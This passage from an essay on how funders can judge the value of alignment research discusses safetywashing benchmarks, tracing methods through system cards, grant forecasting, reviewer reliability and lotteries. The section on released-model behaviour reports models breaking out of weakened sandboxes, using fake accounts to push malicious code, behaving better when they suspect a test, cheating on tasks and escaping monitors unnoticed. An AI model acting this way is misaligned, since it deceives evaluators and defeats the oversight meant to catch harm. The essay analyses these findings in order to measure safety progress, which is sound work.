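| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The benchmarks in the top five rows are therefore at least as closely related to general ability as a typical test of it. QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

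Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave out the facts needed to answer, which can lead a model to fall back on stereotypes. Others supply the facts, so they mostly test reading comprehension, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues write that Google DeepMind has often reported those scores as a safety result.

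The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models because it also rewards right answers. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%.

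When a score correlates highly with general ability, developers would probably have raised it anyway by building more capable models. The rise is therefore poor evidence for a safety grant, even when the score measures something important, such as truthfulness. A funder can partly correct for this by subtracting the gain expected from general ability. Suppose that, judging by other models, greater ability would raise a model's score from 60 to 70. If the new model scores 73, only about three points could be due to safety research.

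A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have a correlation near zero. The sycophancy benchmark's correlation is −66.8%, about as strong as a typical capability benchmark's but negative, although Ren and colleagues group it with the low correlations. Progress on it is better evidence of deliberate work, because more capable models tended to score worse.

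These correlations describe models from 2024, and some may have changed. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its technical report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. That looks like progress against the earlier trend, but Anthropic also reports in the card that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

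### Use by AI developers

Adoption is better evidence that a method is useful than a benchmark score, because a developer has to give up time or computing power to use the method. A funder can look for adoption in system cards and public code, or ask the developer's staff. These checks will miss ideas that spread through conversation or hiring. They can also make very different uses look the same, since one company may try a tool for a single paper while another runs it on every model before release.

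Even complete adoption may reduce risk very little. If a developer replaces a filter that misses 12% of dangerous requests with a grantee's filter that misses 10%, the grantee can truthfully report that a leading company uses its work, but the number of missed requests has fallen by only a sixth. Developers may also work with outside researchers partly to look careful. If funders reward adoption, researchers have a reason to prefer methods that are easy for companies to adopt over methods that would reduce risk more.

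### A fall from 39% to 3.1%

The behaviour of released models is the closest of these measures to actual risk. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

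Mythos 5 is a flattering baseline for a funder of alignment research who wants credit for some of that fall. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested. Measured against Opus 5.5 instead, Mythos 5.2 hardly improved.

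The newer models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. But the effect could be large. If a model recognised the test in 96% of Anthropic's scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of those, it could break out in 78% of the remaining scenarios and still have an overall rate of 3.1%. This is an extreme case, not an estimate, but the 3.1% figure alone can't rule it out.

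Anthropic measures its models' awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an AI judge scored transcripts using evidence from inside the model. The judge linked a concrete choice by the model to its awareness of being tested in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

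A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be big. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without telling them in an opening line that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
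|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating fell by 40% from one model to the next without the line, and by 87% with it. An evaluator whose tests were obviously tests would therefore have reported more than twice the improvement. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative. The 34% may also underestimate cheating in ordinary use, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the line.

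So the newer models probably did improve, but by an unknown amount. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models behave better because of better training or test awareness. Other developers' models have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

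Even if the whole fall were real, it would not show that outside research caused it. Anthropic trained the models and had a strong commercial reason to stop them from attacking strangers. Outsiders may well have helped, for example if Anthropic's staff used a method from a grantee's paper or learned from the AISI incident how serious the problem was. To credit a particular grant, a funder would have to know which change in training reduced the break-outs, where the idea came from, and how soon Anthropic would have found it anyway.

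The result also depends on which behaviour the evaluator measures, so someone who wants to report progress can choose a favourable measure. AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try in the least protected sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 looks much safer than Mythos 5 when evaluators measure how often a model breaks out unasked, but it looks more dangerous than its predecessors when they measure how well it can escape unnoticed.

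Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, because a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

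A funder could learn more by paying someone to repeat peralice's comparison on hundreds of tasks, or to check records of ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Neither is a complete solution. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, so a fall in recorded incidents could mean that monitors are missing more of them.

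### Working backward from a product

Researchers have tried to divide the credit for a technology by starting with a finished product and tracing its sources. The best-known attempt is Project Hindsight, which the US Defense Department ran in the 1960s. Teams of specialists examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, and looked for science and technology that each system's predecessor had not used. They traced each advance back to the point where somebody had the idea and first tested it. They found 710 of these points, which they called events.

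*Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, concluded that the department had paid for more than 85% of the new science and technology in these systems. In 61% of the events, the researchers had been working toward the needs of a specific system. Well under 1% of the events came from basic research with no particular use in mind.

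The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined the development of magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. About 70% of the events it identified in their development were basic research done without a practical goal.

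Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, roughly the 20 years before the study. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that basic research peaked 20 to 30 years before each innovation, so Hindsight's limit would have excluded most of that peak. The TRACES history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with computers in the early 1950s.

The choice of products also affected the results. Hindsight compared new weapons with older versions, where most of the improvement is likely to come from engineering. The TRACES innovations were new kinds of product, some of them obviously close to science. Counting events also gives them equal weight, so the transistor counts for no more than a slightly better fuse. Each agency's study favoured the kind of research the agency paid for, which may not be a coincidence.

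Hindsight's managers also wanted an index of how much value each dollar of research had produced, but they could not create one. More than 80% of the events had contributed to more than one weapon system, so each event's cost had to be divided among them. The value was even harder to divide, because the improvement in a new weapon came from a hundred or more small advances that depended on each other. And industry might have paid for some of that 85% a few years later.

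### Tracing methods through system cards

A similar study of AI safety could start from system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* has already compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they are. A tracing study would use the same documents to find out whose work the developers relied on. Anthropic's recent cards offer several starting points:

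| Outside source | Model | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Mythos 5.2 | An assessment of the model's ability to do AI research |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5.2 | Alignment tests |
| Gray Swan | Mythos 5 | A benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) |
| Epoch AI | Mythos Preview | A public index of general ability, which Anthropic adapted |
| Eleos AI Research | Mythos Preview | Findings on the model's possible welfare |

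Some of these can be traced to grants described earlier. Rob Long, whom Manifund funded in 2023, went on to lead Eleos. Coefficient Giving funds Epoch AI, but Anthropic was already using Epoch's index by April 2026, so no later grant can have caused that use. Checking dates is an easy way to rule out false claims of credit.

Everything in the table measures models or studies them, and nothing in it is a method for training them to behave better. That may be because developers invent most training methods themselves, or because they describe tests in more detail than training. A study that relied only on the cards could therefore make evaluation research look more influential than it is. To avoid this and the other problems of Hindsight and TRACES, the study could work as follows:

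1. Include every card that the main developers published over two years, not just those for models with good safety results.
2. List each safety method and test in the cards, and ask the developers' staff which important ones are missing.
3. Trace each item back 5, 15 and 30 years, and report all three results. For the human feedback training that OpenAI made standard in January 2022, five years is enough to reach the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and 15 years to reach the Tetris experiment of 2008.
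4. Ask the staff what they would have used without each source, and how much longer it would have taken them.
5. Have a second team trace some of the items independently, to see whether it finds the same sources.

The study should also include methods that developers tried and dropped. The US Army's later tracing studies allowed for this. According to *Critical Technology Events (CTEs)*, an event could be a concept that engineers developed but left out of the final weapon.

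Working backward can't show how many grants led nowhere, so the funder would also have to trace a random sample of its grants forward. If 400 grants produced 12 items that appear in system cards, each from a different grant, then about 3% of the grants led to visible use. The backward study would then show how much those 12 items had mattered to the developers.

Developers' accounts of their sources won't be fully independent. For example, METR (2026) drafted its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. That is reasonable for a company's own document, but a tracing study should interview the outside groups separately. If funders started to reward mentions in system cards, research groups might offer developers free testing just to be mentioned. A funder would do better to run a tracing study every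 few years, without warning, than to set grantees a yearly target for mentions.

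## How could a funder value an alignment research portfolio?

A funder can't observe how much its grants reduce AI risk, but it can estimate how much of its money pays for research that would not otherwise happen and that arrives in time to be useful. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on alignment grants. Without the grants, nobody would have paid for 60% of the work. Half of that is left after subtracting the work that the grants displaced elsewhere, and half of what is left arrives in time. The funder has bought $1.5 million of additional, timely work:

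**$10 million × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $1.5 million**

The funder doesn't know any of these fractions precisely. If each could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the answer could be as low as $270,000 or as high as $7.3 million, a 27-fold difference. The extremes are unlikely, because all three fractions would have to be at the same end of their ranges. If the fractions are independent and every value from 0.3 to 0.9 is equally likely, the answer will be between about $0.8 million and $4.4 million nine times out of ten.

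This estimate measures how much research the funding buys, not how much risk that research avoids. Two portfolios that each buy $1.5 million of additional, timely work can still differ greatly in value if one addresses a more important problem.

### A procedure

1. Before making a grant, write down what it should change and by what date.
2. Write down the probability of that change with the grant and without it.
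3. Estimate additionality by asking other funders what they would do. Estimate displacement by asking where the new staff would otherwise work and whether their old employers will replace them.
4. Follow rejected applicants as well as grantees.
5. Review every grant or a random sample, failures included.
6. Have outsiders score the results without knowing who paid for them.
7. Publish the method, with a range for each estimate.

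The funder has to complete the first three steps before making the decision, because afterwards it is too easy to pick an outcome that the project happened to achieve. AI safety funders already do parts of this. In one grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had its recommenders enter numerical estimates of the marginal value of giving to each organisation. But no funder seems to do all of it in public.

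### Forecasts with and without the grant

FutureSearch ran its AI forecasting tool on 18 AI safety proposals open at the end of July 2026. The company's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* reports that the tool estimated each project's chance of success if one donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it, assuming other donors could still step in. The comparison was meant to separate the effect of the money from the funder's skill in choosing projects.

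Success meant that by the end of 2028 a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action based on the project's new work. These are five of the results, with the gain per dollar added:

| Project | Request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Abram Demski's theoretical research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 |
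| ControlAI, a campaign group | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Forethought | $2,900,000 | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |

Across all 18 proposals, the forecast chance of success averaged 47% with full funding and 33% with none. About 70% of the expected success would happen without the donor, which implies additionality of only 30%, the bottom of the range in the $10 million example. Nobody can check these forecasts until the end of 2028, and the company has a product to promote.

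A funder can't use the last column to rank the projects, because the outcomes differ. ControlAI needs 250 parliamentarians to back its statements, while AI Safety Camp needs two of its outputs adopted. Comparing different funding amounts for the same project is safer. The first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 points, or 6 per $100,000, and the next $750,000 adds 16, or about 2 per $100,000.

The reasons behind the forecasts can be more useful than the numbers. FutureSearch explains in its notes that Timaeus had already merged into Resolution and had plenty of money, though its proposal was still open. Anyone considering that grant could have found this out in minutes. FutureSearch also explains that AI companies already use tools from Transluce, another applicant, but rarely name such tools in official documents. The chosen outcome therefore depends partly on whether companies cite the tools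 they use.

Human grantmakers have a longer record. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) was 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except that events given more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of these.

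Prieto attributes the modest score partly to low effort, since staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. The same people usually made and scored the forecasts, which could have made the results look better than they were.

A good record of this kind would show that a funder understands its grantees, but would be weak evidence of its additionality. A funder can test its additionality estimates by comparing its "without the grant" forecasts with what happens to the projects it rejects. If it gives those projects a 30% chance of success on average and 60% succeed, it is underestimating how well projects do without its funding, and probably overestimating its additionality.

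Funders have plenty of rejected projects to check. The UK AISI made 60 grants from over 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, according to Granted AI, a commercial website about grants. Looking up the 740 or so rejected applications, at half an hour each and $50 an hour, would cost about $18,500, or 0.05% of the £27 million fund.

### How well reviewers can rank proposals

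Rejected applicants may resemble the winners more than funders think, which would make them a better comparison group. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues studied how 43 reviewers rated 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers were consistent but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

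Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that all of those applications had eventually won funding. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers can tell excellent proposals from good ones, but not whether they can tell good proposals from bad ones.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, used a much broader set of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, according to a standard formula:

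**reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)**

Here *r* is the reliability of one review and *k* is the number of reviewers. If *r* is 0.25, the average of four reviews has a reliability of 0.57, and it takes nine reviews to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The Norwegian funders used three to five reviewers per application on average and would have needed 8 to 14 to meet that standard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has six recommenders for the main track of its 2026 round, worth $10–20 million. If all six judged every proposal independently and agreed about as much as the Norwegian funders' reviewers, their average would have a reliability of 0.67.

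Training reviewers is unlikely to reduce their disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' stable habits, such as harsh scoring, explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed more than general panel members did.

Reliability can be low even when reviewers don't disagree much. At one of the four funders, reviewers' scores were the closest together but the least reliable, because its applications all got similar scores. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and training grants, possibly because so many proposals were good.

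Reviewers seem better at identifying weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of this gap would be expected by chance. If two reviewers each picked a random fifth of the applications to fund, the second would, on average, agree with 80% of the first reviewer's rejections and 20% of their approvals.

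### Lotteries

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors recommended removing the weaker proposals and choosing among the rest at random. A lottery is useful for valuing grants because its winners and losers differ only by chance. Unlike a cutoff comparison, it doesn't require finding applicants with nearly equal scores.

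New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants this way in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the plausible range was 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. Narrowing the range to about 10% either way would take roughly 1,200 researchers.

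Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applicants who pass a quality check. About 60% of applicants pass. Applications have risen by about 70%, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The increase may reflect the simpler process, but it also means more proposals to check. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what grants of up to two years had produced.

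AI safety funders don't seem to have tried a lottery. A funder with 100 proposals could fund the best 10, reject the weakest 50 and draw 10 winners from the 40 in between. Five rounds would produce 50 winners and 150 comparable losers, which is too few to measure an effect on publications precisely but enough to estimate how often a project goes ahead without the grant. If 60 of the 150 losers did the work anyway, the true rate would probably be between 32% and 48%. Additionality for such projects would then be between 0.52 and 0.68, a much narrower range than 0.3 to 0.9.

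The main drawback of a lottery is that it ignores any ability reviewers may have to rank the middle group. The evidence on reviewers suggests this loss is small. As with a cutoff comparison, the result would apply only to borderline projects.

### Scoring the results

Manifund has been more open about its grants than most funders. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson reviewed three AI safety grants that he liked and three that he thought suited the program less well. The second group included a $200,000 grant to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which he feared might speed up AI development. In 2026 Manifund had Claude rank all its past grants, and put six of the top eight on its public list of hits. Reviewing grants this way takes little work, but the staff still chose which ones to highlight.

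Blind scoring would be more convincing. A funder could take 40 funded projects and 40 comparable rejected ones, remove the names and acknowledgements, and have three outsiders score each project's results. Projects that never happened would score zero, since leaving them out would hide much of what the grants added. At two hours per review and $100 an hour, this would cost $48,000, or about 0.5% of a $10 million portfolio. Individual scores would be unreliable, but an average over 40 projects would be much more reliable. In a small field, some reviewers would recognise the work even without names.

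AI reviewers would be cheaper still, although the evidence for them is weak so far. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six open models on 2,267 British applications. Scores from one of them, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.14 with individual panel members' scores, compared with 0.38 between panel members. The models received only part of each application. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) found a correlation of 0.22 between model scores and experts' average scores on Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores correlated more strongly with one another (0.34), so using several models may mostly repeat the same mistakes.

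Both studies suggest using AI to identify the weakest proposals, but this is already controversial. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* lists news reports about a British funder whose "AI triage" dismayed researchers.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that human scores are a poor guide to results, so an AI model that disagrees with human reviewers isn't necessarily wrong. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes checking AI rankings against four years of the funder's decisions, which shows whether the AI would have chosen similar projects, but not whether those were the right ones. A better test would compare AI scores for old proposals with what the projects achieved, using a model trained before the results came out.

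AI safety funders have begun to use such tools. Manifund's *Announcing Manival* describes a system that searches the web for information about a project and scores the project from 0 to 10. Manifund expected the system to be most useful for finding promising projects to investigate. One user reported that it had lowered a project's score for a lack of information about the team, although the proposal contained plenty.

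### Paying after the results

A funder can avoid judging proposals by paying for good results once they exist. In an impact market, investors pay for a project at the start and receive a share of whatever a larger funder later pays for its results. Manifund was founded to create such markets. *What happened to impact markets?* reports that Manifund's small tests "didn't pan out", because few people are good at early investing and the overhead was too high for small sums. When Manifund proposed a conference session on the subject in 2026, nobody signed up. It still thinks impact markets could work at a larger scale, and suggests that in the meantime charitable founders could start ordinary companies and sell shares.

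Paying afterwards doesn't remove the need to estimate the counterfactual, since a funder could easily reward work that would have happened without the prospect of a prize. Dividing the credit is also difficult. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* values its early grant to Timaeus by crediting Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million. If that share were below about 14%, the grant would no longer repay the regranting budget, even under Manifund's other assumptions. In a real impact market, millions of dollars in investors' returns would depend on that percentage.

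Rewarding good judges may be easier than rewarding good projects. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announces $100,000 in regranting budgets for the people who write the best comments on proposals. This could reward persuasive writing. A funder could reduce that risk by waiting a year and giving the budgets to people whose forecasts came true.

### Which fraction to investigate first

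Learning any one of the three fractions exactly would shrink the $10 million portfolio's range from 27-fold to 9-fold, so the funder should start with whichever is easiest to learn, which is usually additionality. Other funders can say whether they would pay, and rejected applicants can say whether they went ahead. *Announcing Trace* describes a free database that shows who else has supported a project. It covers over 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders, though some of its figures are estimates.

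Richardson gives an example of what such a check can find. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to write a review of AI safety research. Two Manifund regrantors gave $9,000, enough for the basic version, and others then added $17,000. The more expensive version was supposed to include a report for policymakers, but that report never appeared, so the excess went toward the next year's edition. The first $9,000 probably made the review possible, while the later money mainly meant that the next edition was funded earlier.

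Displacement takes longer to assess, because a researcher's former employer may not know for months whether it will replace them. Timeliness is the hardest to assess, because a funder can find out how long similar projects took but not when dangerous AI systems will arrive.

Suppose the funder has $500,000 left and must choose between two grants of equal quality. Grant A would go to an established lab that another funder may support, so the grant's additionality is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Grant B would go to a little-known group for a slower project.

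| | Additionality | Left after displacement | In time | Additional, timely work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 0.3 or 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | $45,000 or $135,000 |
| Grant B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $80,000 |

Without more information, the funder should choose A, which buys $90,000 of additional, timely work on average. If it first calls the other funder and learns that A's additionality is 0.3, it can switch to B and gain $35,000. The call therefore raises the average to $107,500. If both groups would hire from the same pool, learning more about displacement would not change the choice, because a new estimate would raise or lower both values equally.

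The information is worth much more than a phone call would cost. If the grants can be made slightly smaller, the funder could spend up to $81,000 of its $500,000 on getting the information and still break even. Information that is right only three-quarters of the time would be worth about $32,000. But if Grant B bought only $40,000 of additional, timely work, the information would be worth nothing, because the funder would choose A whatever it learned.

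### What different funders can afford

The same check is worth 100 times less for a $5,000 grant, at most about $800. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes planned grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and at that size a funder can justify spending an hour or two on each. That is enough time to write down an outcome and two probabilities, look up the applicant in Trace and email a larger funder. The blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of the 654 applications it received in 2025. It turned some down because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, according to its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Small funders could share the cost of a deeper evaluation, since many of them consider the same projects.

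Large funders can afford all seven steps. For Coefficient Giving, half a percent of a $1 billion budget would be $5 million a year, enough for lotteries, blind scoring and an occasional study tracing methods back to their sources. Its staff are short of time, so it would have to hire outsiders, which would also make the results more credible. It would learn most by studying the types of grant it expects to make again.

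Governments have the most applicants and can require them to let researchers follow them for several years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes over £8 billion a year, is already opening up data on up to 2,000 proposals to test whether AI can help reviewers, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The same data could show what happened to the projects UKRI rejected. A government could also run a lottery across several programs, which might supply the 1,200 researchers needed for a precise estimate.

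Evaluation also takes time that its budget doesn't include. If the decisive AI systems have a 20% chance of arriving each year, a three-month delay for extra review removes about 5% of a project's chance of being in time. Applicants' time can be a bigger loss than the delay. If each of the 800 applications to the UK's Alignment Project took 40 hours, at $100 an hour, the applicants' time was worth $3.2 million, or about 9% of the fund. A short first application, with a full one only from those who pass, would probably save more money than any evaluation would cost.
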